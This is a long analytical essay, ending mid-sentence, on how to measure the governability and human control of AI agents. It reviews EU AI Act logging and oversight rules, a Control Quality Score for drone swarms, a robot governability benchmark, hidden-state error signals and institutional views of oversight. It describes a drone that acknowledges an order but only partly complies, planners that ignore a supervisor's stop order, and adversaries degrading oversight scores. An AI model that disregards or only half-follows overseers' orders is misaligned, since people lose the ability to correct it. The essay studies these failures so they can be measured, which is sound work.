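Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to make their functioning traceable. The basic requirement does not specify which fields a log must contain or mention protection against tampering, so a company could have the required capability and still be unable to show who approved a payment.

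The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July 2026. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the law's number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, it is 2 August 2028. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably belongs to neither group, so Article 12 might never apply to it.

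Technical standards are meant to fill in the details. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC 24970) describes common logging capabilities and a model of the information to record. A separate European draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. On 5 June, Smith (2026) wrote in *Two standards, one architecture* that both would support Article 12 but neither was final. ISO lists its standard as under publication, with only the final production steps left. The catalogue entry for the European adoption of the ISO standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a planned publication date of 14 June 2027, which would leave companies less than six months to apply it before the first deadline.

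## Scores for human control and for governability as a whole

Good records help an auditor after a bad payment, but the manager would rather prevent it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses prevention by requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. How far these measures must go depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

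The only numerical requirement in Article 14 is that at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The article sets no maximum time for halting a system and no minimum rate at which overseers must notice faults. Like Article 12, it will not apply before December 2027.

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024, on the controllability of automated AI systems, is closer to engineering. Its scope covers state observability, the process and cost of transferring control, how to react to uncertainty during a transfer, and ways to verify all of these. For the invoice agent, the manager would need to see whether the agent is waiting for approval or already sending a payment. If she takes over, the cost includes the time she needs to find out what the agent has done and any resulting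 late payments. The scope lists principles, characteristics and approaches, but no maximum delay or cost that a company could test against.

### Takeover times

Researchers on automated driving have measured human control for years, for example by timing how long drivers take to resume control when the car prompts them. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over at random, non-urgent moments. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. If designers allowed only the median time, half the drivers would not have enough.

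Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, a car that has asked its driver to take over must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. The slowest drivers in the simulator would have missed that deadline.

Takeover time is a good metric because it describes the driver and the car together, it has a ratio scale, and another laboratory can repeat the procedure. But it is incomplete, because a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may still steer badly. A company could similarly measure the manager's control over its invoice agent by sending her test alerts at random moments and recording how often she cancels the payment before the bank sends it.

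### The Control Quality Score

Anyone who measures control by takeover time assumes that the driver has control once she acts. But an AI agent may acknowledge an order and then carry on much as before. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a Control Quality Score for military AI agents, which covers this failure and five other ways of losing control. Software would compute the score continuously during a mission from six components, each between 0 and 1.

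| Component | Calculation | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 1 minus the average distance between what operators meant and what the agent understood | 0.7 |
| Correction | Actual change in behaviour divided by the intended change, then divided by a target and capped at 1 | 0.6 |
| Shared beliefs | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key assessment, as a share of a maximum gap | 0.6 |
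| Reversibility | Unspent share of an "irreversibility budget" | 0.3 |
| Freshness | 1 minus the time since the last confirmed briefing, as a share of a maximum time | 0.5 |
| Swarm coherence | Share of agents that respond correctly to test commands and follow their orders | 0.7 |

The irreversibility budget limits how much irreversible action an agent can take before it must ask again. Every tool call has a score between 0, for something like a read-only database query, and 1, for something like authorising the release of a weapon. The commander sets the total score an agent may reach before asking. The test commands are small, harmless corrections that the agent cannot distinguish from ordinary orders.

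The score is the lowest of the six components:

$$\text{CQS}(t) = \min\big(n_1(t),\, n_2(t),\, \dots,\, n_6(t)\big)$$

When the score is above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander monitors more closely. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they may only protect themselves and hold position, and they need permission for each action. Below 0.2, they carry out a preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base. Software outside the agents enforces the restrictions so that the agents cannot reason their way around them. Any fall below 0.6 leads to a review after the incident.

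Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. At minute 23, an adversary feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and three drones accept it. At minute 28, the commander orders the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply, but the third acknowledges the order and shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from the target. At minute 33, the commander resets that drone's beliefs about the target. The table also gives the average of the six components for comparison.

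| Component | Minute 0 | Minute 23 | Minute 28 | Minute 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Correction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Shared beliefs | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Reversibility | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Freshness | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Swarm coherence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Minimum (the score)** | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
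| **Average** | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

At minute 28, the minimum of 0.58 restricts the drones to reversible actions, whereas the average of 0.78 would only have led to closer monitoring. At minute 23, the average would not have led even to closer monitoring. For weapons, using the minimum seems right because it is more cautious.

Sahoo also claims that the minimum captured the joint decline of the correction and belief components, but it could not have, because it depends only on the lowest component. The score at minute 28 would still have been 0.58 if the third drone had obeyed perfectly, making the correction component 1.0, or if all six components had fallen to 0.58. The drone's disobedience, the most alarming event in the story, therefore affects the score only if it also widens the gap in beliefs.

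The drone's disobedience would affect the whole score if the scenario used the same target throughout. The drone made 40% of the intended change, and that gives a correction component of 0.67 only when divided by a target of 0.6. But the correction values at minutes 0 and 33 fit only a target of 1. If the target were also 1 at minute 28, the correction component and the whole score would both be 0.40, at the threshold for the next level of restriction. Because 0.67 is above the alert level of 0.6, the commander's dashboard would not flag the correction component, even though an agent with a ratio of 0.4 would fail the certification test that the same paper proposes. Swarm coherence should probably also have fallen, to seven eighths, since one drone was not following its orders.

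The thresholds interact in ways a commander might not expect. In the scenario, each drone has an irreversibility budget of 5.0. Spending more than 2.0 lowers the reversibility component below 0.6, which restricts the drone to reversible actions and freezes the rest of its budget. The commander has therefore in effect authorised only 2.0, and the alert at 0.3 comes too late to be useful. Freshness has the same problem, because agents briefed every 15 minutes would need a maximum time of more than 75 minutes to stay above 0.8 between briefings. The reported recovery to 0.86 at minute 45 is also impossible unless the commander enlarged the budget, because the reversibility component was at 0.71 and spending can only lower it.

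The belief component has weaker construct validity than the others because it treats disagreement as a loss of control. A drone that correctly spots a target its operator doubts will lower the score. A drone that reported the operator's own confidence back would get a perfect 1.0. The component would therefore reward an agent for hiding what it has noticed, even though the manager or commander needs that information.

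Using the minimum also makes the score easy to attack, since an adversary has to degrade only one component to restrict every drone. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests concealing the thresholds and varying them at random. Sahoo also acknowledges that the components still need calibration against real data and that the briefings, alerts and test commands might overload operators, but the scenario doesn't test either concern.

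### A benchmark for robots

The Control Quality Score is meant for systems in use, whereas the benchmark EmbodiedGovBench tests robots before use and scores them on seven dimensions of governability. Each scenario begins normally, and then the testers disturb it, for example by tightening the robot's permissions in the middle of a task, degrading a sensor, making a grasp fail, installing a new version of a capability or having a supervisor order the robot to stop. Qin and colleagues argue that tests without such disturbances would overestimate governability, because testers can't tell whether anyone could correct a system if it never needs correcting.

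They ran 25 household scenarios for each of these five disturbances. They did not test groups of robots or whether policies carry over to new settings. In about a fifth of the scenarios, no action satisfied every requirement (for example, because two policies contradicted each other), so even a well-governed robot could not get a perfect score.

The benchmark groups its measures into four families and averages them. One planner had a governance layer that checked permissions, software versions and changing conditions. Another rated each action by how likely it was to succeed, a third wrote its own control code, and a fourth considered only whether it would complete the task.

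| Planner | Permissions | Recovery | Upgrades | Accountability | Average | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance layer | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.944 | 69.6% |
| Rates likely success | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.723 | 89.6% |
| Writes control code | 0.641 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.568 | 0.636 | 88.0% |
| Task only | 0.593 | 0.998 | 0.325 | 0.392 | 0.577 | 89.6% |

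The last three planners completed almost the same share of tasks but had quite different governance scores, which supports the claim that task success doesn't measure governability. The planner with the governance layer came first, but this is much weaker evidence because the researchers gave it a component for nearly everything the benchmark tests.

In the permission tests, only 4.7% of actions by the planner that rates likely success were unauthorised, compared with 34.1% for the task-only planner. The first planner does not check actions against a policy. It gave low ratings to actions outside its training, and these often happened to be the forbidden ones. This protection is unreliable because it would disappear if someone trained the planner to open cabinets and then forbade it to open them.

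The planners' recovery scores are nearly the same, which Qin and colleagues attribute to scenarios that were not demanding enough. Averaging in a component on which every planner scores about 1.0 raises all the totals and brings them closer together. The permission scores are also hard to reconstruct. The published formula averages three measures, which would give the task-only planner about 0.26 based on its permission test results. Its reported score is 0.593, so that score seems to include something more.

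The governance layer appears to reduce task success by about 20 percentage points, but nearly half of that gap comes from the override scenarios. In those, the governed planner completed 52% of tasks, while two planners that never detected the supervisor's order completed all of them. A robot that stops when a person tells it to will often leave its task unfinished, and it seems wrong to count this as a loss of performance.

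Qin and colleagues argue that theirs is not just another safety benchmark, because safety is only one part of governability. A robot could avoid every hazard by refusing most tasks, yet still be poorly governable because it never asks a person for review in time and leaves no usable records. A robot might also work smoothly for months, without causing any harm, on permissions that an upgrade had made invalid.

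### A warning before the error

Another group of papers defines governability by what happens inside a language model. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Ruddell, 2026) defines it as the degree to which people can detect a model's errors before it commits to an output and correct them once detected. On a given task, a model is "governable" if people can do both, "monitor only" if they can only detect errors, "steer blind" if they can only correct them, and "ungovernable" if they can do neither.

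The signal comes from the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it writes. Ruddell treats their changes as movement and calculates

$$\varrho = \frac{\|a\|}{\|v\|}$$

where $v$ is the velocity of the hidden state and $a$ is its acceleration. A high value means that the direction of movement is changing sharply. Ruddell calls this tension and interprets it as resistance to a wrong answer.

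In the main test, a model starts with 8, doubles it, subtracts 4 and multiplies the result by the number of steps so far. The expected answer is 36. A second version of the prompt redefines "step" to include reading the problem, which leads the model to answer 48. Three of the six models could not follow the test's format. In Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, tension rose 57 tokens before the model settled on 48, which gives a warning of one to two seconds on ordinary hardware. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave no warning.

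The warning appeared reliably only when Phi-3-mini always chose its most likely next token. When it sampled tokens at random, as many applications let models do, the warning appeared in only 17 of 50 runs. Ruddell leaves a full analysis of the tradeoff between misses and false alarms to later work.

It is also doubtful that the test measures errors. The second prompt defines "step" in a way that makes 48 the correct answer, so a model that answers 48 has followed its instructions. Another test tells the model to add before multiplying in 2 + 3 × 6 and counts the resulting 30 as an error. The tension may therefore reflect a conflict between an unusual instruction and a familiar rule. Detecting such conflicts could help identify some manipulated prompts, but it is much narrower than detecting that a model is wrong.

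A follow-up paper, *Structural Rigidity and the 57-Token Predictive Window* (Ruddell, 2026), supports the narrower reading. Ruddell tested eight configurations on nine prompts about obscure facts, false premises and events the models had no information about, and found no advance warning in any of the 72 cases. He did not systematically save the models' answers, so in some cases the models may have corrected the false premise instead of inventing something.

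The follow-up describes a cohort of seven models but gives governability results for only five, with up to 72 billion parameters. Only Phi-3-mini showed a warning signal in advance, and only without its chat template, the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply. With the template, its answers were the same but the signal nearly vanished. Ruddell's ratio of total tension on the wrong answer to total tension on the right one was 19.5 without the template and 1.04 with it, and no other model exceeded 1.04.

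Ruddell suggests that a standard could require a ratio above 5.0 for a model to count as governable. He calls this figure illustrative and says he has not validated it statistically. Any threshold between 1.04 and 19.5 would sort these models the same way, so the data give no reason to prefer 5.0. In March 2026, he sent a summary of the earlier work to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was collecting comments on the security of AI agents. That summary predates the threshold, which he intends to include in a later filing.

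The claim that pretraining permanently fixes the signal is also weak. In one experiment, Mistral's ratio stayed near 1 after light fine-tuning, and Ruddell concluded that such training does not change the underlying geometry. But one kind of fine-tuning cut the tension on both answers from more than 100 to about 2, a large change that the ratio does not show. The follow-up also attributes Phi-3-mini's signal to training after pretraining.

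Ruddell repeated the Phi-3-mini result on a second computer and got nearly the same numbers. He asks for independent replication but reports none. The earlier paper omits the full formulas and detection thresholds, which are available on request. It also discloses that he founded a company that sells assessments based on the method. Until an independent group tests more models on real errors, the signal is best regarded as a curious property of one small model.

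Even a reliable signal would matter less for an agent than these papers suggest. When the invoice agent's model produces a wrong amount, it has only produced text. The company can still check the whole proposed payment before anything reaches the bank, and a supervisor that holds each payment for approval needs no signal from inside the model. A warning before the model produces its output would be more valuable where there is no time for such a check.

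### Risk as a margin

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, do not try to give an agent a fixed grade. They decide about one action at a time, by comparing the evidence that the agent can perform it correctly with an estimate of the risks that a check of that action alone would miss. The system allows an action $x$ only if

$$S(x) \ge \hat B(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat B(x) = U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x)$$

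Here $S$ is the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly, and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. $U$ is the uncertainty that arises when the agent's recent behaviour drifts from its usual pattern. $SB$ is structural bias, such as blocking one group of customers more often than another. $RG$, the "reality gap", is the risk that a harmless-looking action is part of a harmful sequence. For example, one transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same account may be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit.

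Suppose the invoice agent has $S = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the three risks are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The right side of the inequality is 0.5, so the payment goes through. If the payment is the fifth of its kind and $RG$ rises to 0.5, the right side is 0.9 and the system blocks it. The system would also block the payment if all three risks rose by 0.15, because the right side would be 0.95. A rise of 0.15 in only one of them would be acceptable. The sum therefore captures joint decline, unlike the minimum in the Control Quality Score.

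A sum also lets a strength offset a weakness, so an agent with an excellent record gets more room for suspicious behaviour. A patient fraudster would exploit this. The terms can be added only if they share a scale, but the proposed estimate of drift is a statistical distance with no upper limit, while the estimate of bias comes from a test of two proportions. The method of converting them to a common scale will determine many of the decisions.

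Marín and Chaudhary also define a Viability Index between −1 and +1 for the system as a whole, and they extrapolate its trend to predict when the index will cross a limit. Their system can respond to danger by tightening its limits or stopping the agent, but it isn't allowed to relax earlier restrictions by itself. They think decline matters within hundreds of operations, citing a simulation of 847 workflows in which half the cases of decline began by the 73rd interaction.

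The paper presents a design and a software library but leaves quantitative evaluation to later work. It acknowledges that the three terms might not cover every kind of failure, including some kinds of deception. It also states a preference for false alarms over missed violations, but the rewards it quotes for tuning the system seem to contradict this, because they penalise a false alarm twice as heavily as a miss.

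### Average, minimum, product or profile

Each of these proposals has to combine different measurements, and how it combines them can decide which system looks better. Suppose a company is comparing two invoice agents. Testers measure how often the manager notices a bad payment, how often her stop order works in time, and how often an auditor can later reconstruct a payment. Agent A scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, and Agent B scores 0.65 on all three.

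| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.73 | 0.65 | A |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.65 | B |
| Product | 0.32 | 0.27 | A |

With the average, A's good visibility and records can compensate for its unreliable stop order, which is impossible with the minimum. The product falls whenever any component falls, so it reflects combined declines that the minimum misses, but it also falls as the number of components grows. Six components of 0.9 each have a product of 0.53, so a commander who kept the same thresholds would restrict the drones.

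The minimum was the safest way to combine levels of a single ordinal scale, such as how quickly two companies can stop different kinds of payment. It loses this advantage when the components have different scales. Suppose the testers decide that a stop order needs to work only half the time, so they divide the stop rates by a target of 0.5 and cap the results at 1. A's rate becomes 0.8 and B's becomes 1. The minimum is now 0.8 for A and still 0.65 for B, so A now scores higher than B even though neither agent has changed. The same kind of choice determined whether the Control Quality Score at minute 28 was 0.58 or 0.40. Without the cap, dividing the stop rates by a target could never change which agent has the higher product, because it would multiply both products by the same factor.

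The choice of weights raises the same difficulty for averages. Qin and colleagues tried three sets of weights, and their four planners kept the same order under all three. The average, the minimum and the product of the four family scores also give that order. If the other three families share the remaining weight equally, accountability would need more than about 68% of the total for the planner that writes code to take second place from the planner that rates likely success. The choice of rule therefore hardly matters for these four systems. Systems with less lopsided results could easily change places, as the two invoice agents do.

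The best reason for a single score is that it makes decisions easier. A commander with a few seconds cannot weigh six numbers for each of eight drones, and a purchasing department has to choose one product. A single score with a fixed formula also makes it harder for a seller to advertise only the dimension on which its product scores best.

A profile, which reports each component separately, shows what needs repair. The governed planner averaged 0.944 even though it scored only 0.32 for adapting its plans after an upgrade. Qin and colleagues therefore treat their composite score as secondary to the separate scores. But a profile often leaves two systems unranked because each scores higher on some components.

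Automatic responses don't require a single score, however. Restricting the drones when the minimum falls below 0.6 is the same as restricting them when any component falls below 0.6, and there is no reason to use the same threshold for every component. A commander could allow the irreversibility budget to fall to 0.3 while insisting on 0.7 for interpretation, as the dashboard alerts already do. The commander could also match the response to the problem, such as by issuing a new briefing when the old one is outdated or restricting only the drone that disobeys.

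Combining numbers makes most sense when the components are steps in one process. To prevent a bad payment, the manager must notice it and her stop order must work. If these events are independent, she prevents 36% of bad payments with Agent A and 42% with Agent B, so B is better at prevention even though its overall product is lower. Backups require a different formula. If the bank also blocked 90% of bad payments independently of the manager, only 6.4% would get through with A and 5.8% with B, and the difference between the agents would matter much less.

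A is better on the auditor's ability to reconstruct payments, by 0.9 to 0.65, but this ability is not a step in preventing them. To choose an overall winner, the company would have to decide how many prevented payments are worth as much as one that it can explain afterwards. A company that expects lawsuits may reasonably decide differently from one that expects fraud.

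## The view that governability belongs to institutions

Some social scientists treat governability as a property of the whole arrangement of governors and governed. They developed the idea for fisheries, years before anyone applied it to AI agents. In the case of agents, a stop order can protect a company only if someone is watching the agent and has the authority to give the order, and tests of the agent alone cannot establish whether that person exists.

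### A property of the whole arrangement

*Interactive governance and governability* (Kooiman, Bavinck and colleagues, 2008) defines governability as the overall capacity for governance of a "societal entity or system". It divides such an entity into a system-to-be-governed, a governing system and the interactions between the two. In a fishery, the system-to-be-governed runs from the fish to the consumer's plate. The governing system includes companies and campaign groups as well as the state, and the interactions range from regulation to protest. Governability is a "composite property" of all three parts. For the invoice agent, those parts would be the agent and its suppliers, the finance department and its rules, and every approval, alert, stop order and complaint that passes between them.

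Kooiman and colleagues argue that governability depends on what is being governed, not only on the governors. Some things are harder to govern because their parts differ more, depend on each other more or change faster. Governability also varies with time and place. Two people might easily oversee an invoice agent that deals with 50 suppliers in one currency, then lose track of it after a merger brings 2,000 suppliers in 12 currencies, even though the agent's software hasn't changed.

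Their most awkward claim for measurement is that a system's boundaries depend on who is looking at it. They expect judgments about governability to become stronger as researchers and governors come to agree on what the system is. In 2008 they left developing actual measures as the next step.

### Scoring fisheries

In the same journal issue, Chuenpagdee, Kooiman and Pullin (2008) tried out a set of ratings in *Assessing Governability in Capture Fisheries, Aquaculture and Coastal Zones*. They compared wild fishing, fish farming and coastal zone management on five criteria, using a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high".

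The first criterion is how diverse, complex, changeable and extensive the governed system is, since more of each makes it less governable. The next three concern the governing system. Fit is whether the governors' understanding of the problem, their instruments and their actions suit the goal. Responsiveness is whether the mix of self-government, state control and shared control deals with problems as they arise. Performance covers everything from daily problem-solving to institutions and principles. The last criterion is whether governors and governed interact at all.

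| Criterion | Wild fisheries | Fish farming | Coastal zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the governed system | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Fit | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Responsiveness | Low | Moderate | Very low |
| Performance | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Interactions | Moderate | High | Moderate |

The three researchers then agreed on an overall ranking, with fish farming first, wild fisheries second and coastal zones last. They give no formula, but if the criteria count equally, any numbering that keeps the levels in order produces this ranking. Sorted from worst to best, the ratings for fish farming match those for wild fisheries except that the best one is "high" instead of "moderate", and the ratings for coastal zones are never above those for wild fisheries. Unequal weights could change the ranking. For example, if the levels are numbered 1 to 5, wild fisheries would come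 first once the first two criteria carried more than half of the total weight.

The separate ratings are more useful than the ranking because they give a ministry specific problems to work on. Chuenpagdee and colleagues say their main aim was to find where governance could improve. Fish farming, for example, got a low rating for fit partly because people in many countries know it only from reports of polluted fjords and destroyed mangroves. Its rules are also often ineffective or out of date.

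The overall ranking could easily mislead the same ministry. Fish farming came first largely because farmers run their own farms, but it is governable mainly by those farmers and responds rather poorly to state control.

Chuenpagdee and colleagues call their results preliminary and subjective, and they ask for further testing. Their rating of fish farming shows why it is needed. They considered interactions in the industry to be strong partly because it had grown by about 9% a year for more than 20 years, which they thought impossible otherwise. A rating inferred from success cannot then help to explain that success. They also admit that they rated whether interactions exist and not how good they are, so a company would get credit for having a manager who receives every alert, even if the manager deletes them all unread.

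Chuenpagdee and Svein Jentoft later expanded the framework to four stages, which also cover how intractable the problem is and who holds power. Song and colleagues doubt that anybody can complete a full assessment, which they call a "herculean task". They observe that existing studies have covered only one or two steps and that the framework has no rule for combining the findings. The framework also requires an assessor to separate governors from governed in advance, which makes little sense for an island community that governs itself.

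Song and colleagues propose an alternative view, in which governors have capacity only to the extent that the governed go along with them. They cite programmes for community management of natural resources that failed because the communities did not share the enthusiasm of officials and donors. If this is right, a company can find out whether it has the power to stop an agent only by giving orders and seeing what happens, not by reading a job description or a product manual. Song and colleagues concede that their approach is weak at producing policy recommendations and "harder to pin down", so it gives companies a reason to test their control over agents but not much of a metric for it.

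### When the audit becomes the goal

Once a company knows what assessors will measure, it can improve its score without improving its oversight. Power's *The Audit Society* (1999) traces the rise of auditing to political demands for accountability and argues that audits impose their own values on the organisations they examine, often with harmful effects. According to LSE, where he works, Power found that organisations were introducing numerical performance measures to become "auditable". A high score may therefore show mainly that an organisation has learned to produce what auditors check.

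A log can score well on the auditability measures that Nian and colleagues proposed even if the approvals it records involved almost no review. Suppose the company adds the missing approver field to its payment log and requires the manager to approve every invoice. She gets 240 a day and clears them in half an hour, spending seven and a half seconds on each. The log now names a real approver for every payment, so an auditor can check whether each payment followed the approval rules. The agent hasn't forged her approvals, but she has barely looked at the invoices. To discover this, an auditor would have to slip some faulty invoices into the batch and count how many she rejects.

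In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power discusses three weaknesses that critics found in his book: a focus on the United Kingdom, a tendency to "sample on the dependent variable", and the lack of a mechanism to explain why the effects of auditing persist. The second criticism is that he chose cases in which the effect was already present. Such cases show that auditing can distort an organisation, but not how often it does. A model developed after the book, set out in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, addresses the missing mechanism by describing how audit trails shape the dispositions of the people who keep them. Under this model, auditing can also add value. A good audit score is therefore still evidence of good oversight, though weaker evidence than it appears to be if the company knew the questions in advance.

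### Drawing the boundary too tightly

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) describes five mistakes that researchers make when they define a social property inside a technical system. The paper is about fairness, but at least three of the mistakes also apply to governability.

The "framing trap" is a failure to model the whole system in which a property such as fairness has to hold. A risk score for criminal defendants might satisfy a formal definition of fairness, but if judges follow it for some defendants and overrule it for others, the decisions may still be unfair. Similarly, an agent might obey every stop order in a laboratory but then be used by a company where nobody gives stop orders.

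The "portability trap" is assuming that what worked in one setting will work in another. The "ripple effect trap" is failing to notice that new technology changes the people around it. After a thousand correct payments, the manager will probably read the next invoice less carefully, so a measurement of her oversight taken in the first week may overstate it by the sixth month.

Social properties may still be measurable. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) borrows methods that social scientists use for properties that can't be observed directly, such as socioeconomic status. When people dispute what a concept means, researchers have to state which meaning they are using so that others can challenge it. They can then test the measure for construct validity in several ways.

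Human oversight could be scored by the share of stop orders an agent obeys. One test of this score is whether it covers the whole concept, and it fails because it ignores whether anybody notices a reason to give an order. A second test is whether the score agrees with other measures of oversight, such as the judgments of people who investigate payment errors. A third test, of "consequential validity", concerns the effects of using the score, which include the problem Power worries about. If managers began issuing pointless stop orders that the agent could easily obey, the score would rise but would no longer be a meaningful measure of oversight.

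### One agent, two teams

Suppose two companies buy the same invoice agent, with the same settings and the same logs. The agent sends an alert about every unusual payment, and the bank makes the payment 30 minutes later unless somebody cancels it. At the first company, a team answers alerts within ten minutes and any member may cancel. At the second, alerts go to a shared mailbox that one employee reads each morning, and she needs a director's permission to cancel anything. The first company will stop most of the bad payments that trigger an alert, and the second almost none. Any test of the agent alone would give both companies the same result.

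Jentoft (2007), in *Limits of governability*, describes the governance of fisheries and coasts as a relationship between two systems, and the example suggests that governing the agent is also such a relationship. If so, we can't say how governable the agent is without specifying who governs it.

Governability can be measured in the same way as distance, which is easy to measure once someone specifies both endpoints. For example, a tester can report that a particular team, which can cancel payments without asking permission, stops 90% of the faulty payments that a particular agent prepares. The result depends on the system, the overseers, their powers and their rules, all of which the tester can specify.

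Control theorists have always measured controllability this way. Kalman's test applies to a system together with its inputs, so the same house passes with the attic duct open and fails with it closed. Likewise, a monitorability score depends on the monitor, and what people can get a language model to output depends on who writes the prompt. Relations can be measured just as properties can, but anyone who reports one has to specify both the system and the inputs, monitor or prompt writer it was measured with.

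Part of the dispute is about where to draw the system's boundary. Kooiman and colleagues can call governability a property of the system because they count the governors as part of it. In practice, a buyer needs to know whether a result obtained with one team is informative about another team.

It does give her some information, because the agent's design limits what any team can achieve. If the bank paid at once, even the best team could not cancel a payment after an alert. A laboratory can estimate this limit by testing the agent with an attentive team that has full authority. Both companies in the example have the same limit, but the second performs far below it. A developer can also make the agent less dependent on its overseers. If the agent paid only after somebody approved, no bad payments would go through while the team was absent, but no good ones would either.

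Song and colleagues raise the harder objection that the two sides keep changing each other. A team that gets 50 false alarms a day may stop answering promptly, and the 90% figure would then be out of date even though the staff, their powers and the agent's settings had not changed. Testers can deal with this only by dating the measurement and repeating it.

### Will, goals and legitimacy

Identifying the overseers and their powers does not establish whether they will use those powers. An employee with full authority to cancel a payment may hesitate if it is going to the chief executive's favourite supplier. Planted test payments can measure some of this reluctance, provided the staff do not know which payments are planted. Even then, what she does in a test at a quiet time is weak evidence of what she would do at the end of a bad quarter, with a real customer waiting.

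A score for control also does not show whose goals the control serves. Suppose the finance director tells the agent to delay paying every invoice until the last legal day, and it obeys perfectly. The agent is highly governable for her, but her suppliers, who need the money, have no say. Consulting the suppliers would not necessarily give them influence, and counting participants would not show whether it did. Kooiman and colleagues cite a study of coastal planning in Norway in which fishing, fish farming and tourism were all represented, but their influence reflected whether their economic importance was rising or falling.

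Legitimacy, meaning whether the people in charge are entitled to be in charge, is even harder to measure. A survey can show whether employees and suppliers accept the arrangement, but they may accept it because they have no alternative or do not know how it works. Kooiman and colleagues assume that governance without a normative basis becomes ineffective "in the long run". If so, researchers could look for legitimacy indirectly by comparing how long different arrangements last. But without some idea of how long the long run is, no result would count against the assumption.

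### How much is the agent and how much is the team?

For the parts that testers can measure, an experiment could show how much of the variation comes from each side. Researchers would pair every agent with every team, plant the same faulty payments in each pairing and record the share that the team stopped in time. For agent $i$ and team $j$, that share is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the effect of the agent, $b_j$ is the effect of the team, and $c_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to that pairing, including chance. Here are some invented results:

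| Agent | Fully staffed team | Understaffed team |
|---|---|---|
| Holds payments for an hour | 90% | 30% |
| Holds payments for ten minutes | 50% | 10% |

The average is 45%. The choice of agent moves the result by 15 points in either direction, the choice of team by 25 and the pairing by 5. In proportion to the squares of these effects, the teams account for 71% of the variation, the agents for 26% and the pairings for 3%. Real results like these would support the institutional view. If the agents accounted for nearly all the variation, testing them alone would be enough for most purposes. A large pairing effect would count against both views, because neither the agent's score nor the team's would then predict how the two do together.

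Most existing studies vary only the system or only its overseer. Qin and colleagues compared four robot planners with one simulated supervisor, while Eriksson and Stanton timed 26 drivers in one simulated car. Fu and colleagues came closer to varying both by testing three chain-of-thought monitors on the reasoning of the same three models. About 81% of the variation in their nine scores is attributable to the models, 10% to the monitors and 9% to the pairings. But without Mistral's model, which was much harder to monitor than the two Qwen models, the monitors account for more than 98%.

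How much of governability lies in the system depends on how much the systems being compared differ from one another and how much their overseers differ. Researchers should therefore choose systems and overseers that fit the decision at hand. A regulator would want agents and oversight teams drawn at random from those in use. A company that already has its oversight team only needs to know how the available agents perform with that team.

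A company could also test its own rules without buying a second agent. In randomly chosen weeks, the company with the shared mailbox could let its employee cancel payments without asking the director, and compare those weeks with the rest. If she stopped no more bad payments in those weeks, her lack of authority was not the main obstacle, and the company should probably pay somebody to read the alerts as they arrive.

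## What proof and testing can establish

The rate measured in an experiment with planted payments applies only to the kinds of payment that were planted, whereas a proof would cover every payment. Several writers argue that such proofs are mathematically impossible for advanced AI, and most rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

### Rice's theorem

The theorem applies to properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever pays an unapproved account, but not to properties of its text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

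The proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, then runs forever if the result is "stops" and stops if the result is "runs forever", so either result would be wrong.

Now suppose a company had a checker that could tell, for every program, whether it ever pays an unapproved account. To learn whether some program $M$ stops, an engineer could write a new program $P_M$ that simulates $M$ without letting it reach the bank, and afterwards pays an unapproved account. Then

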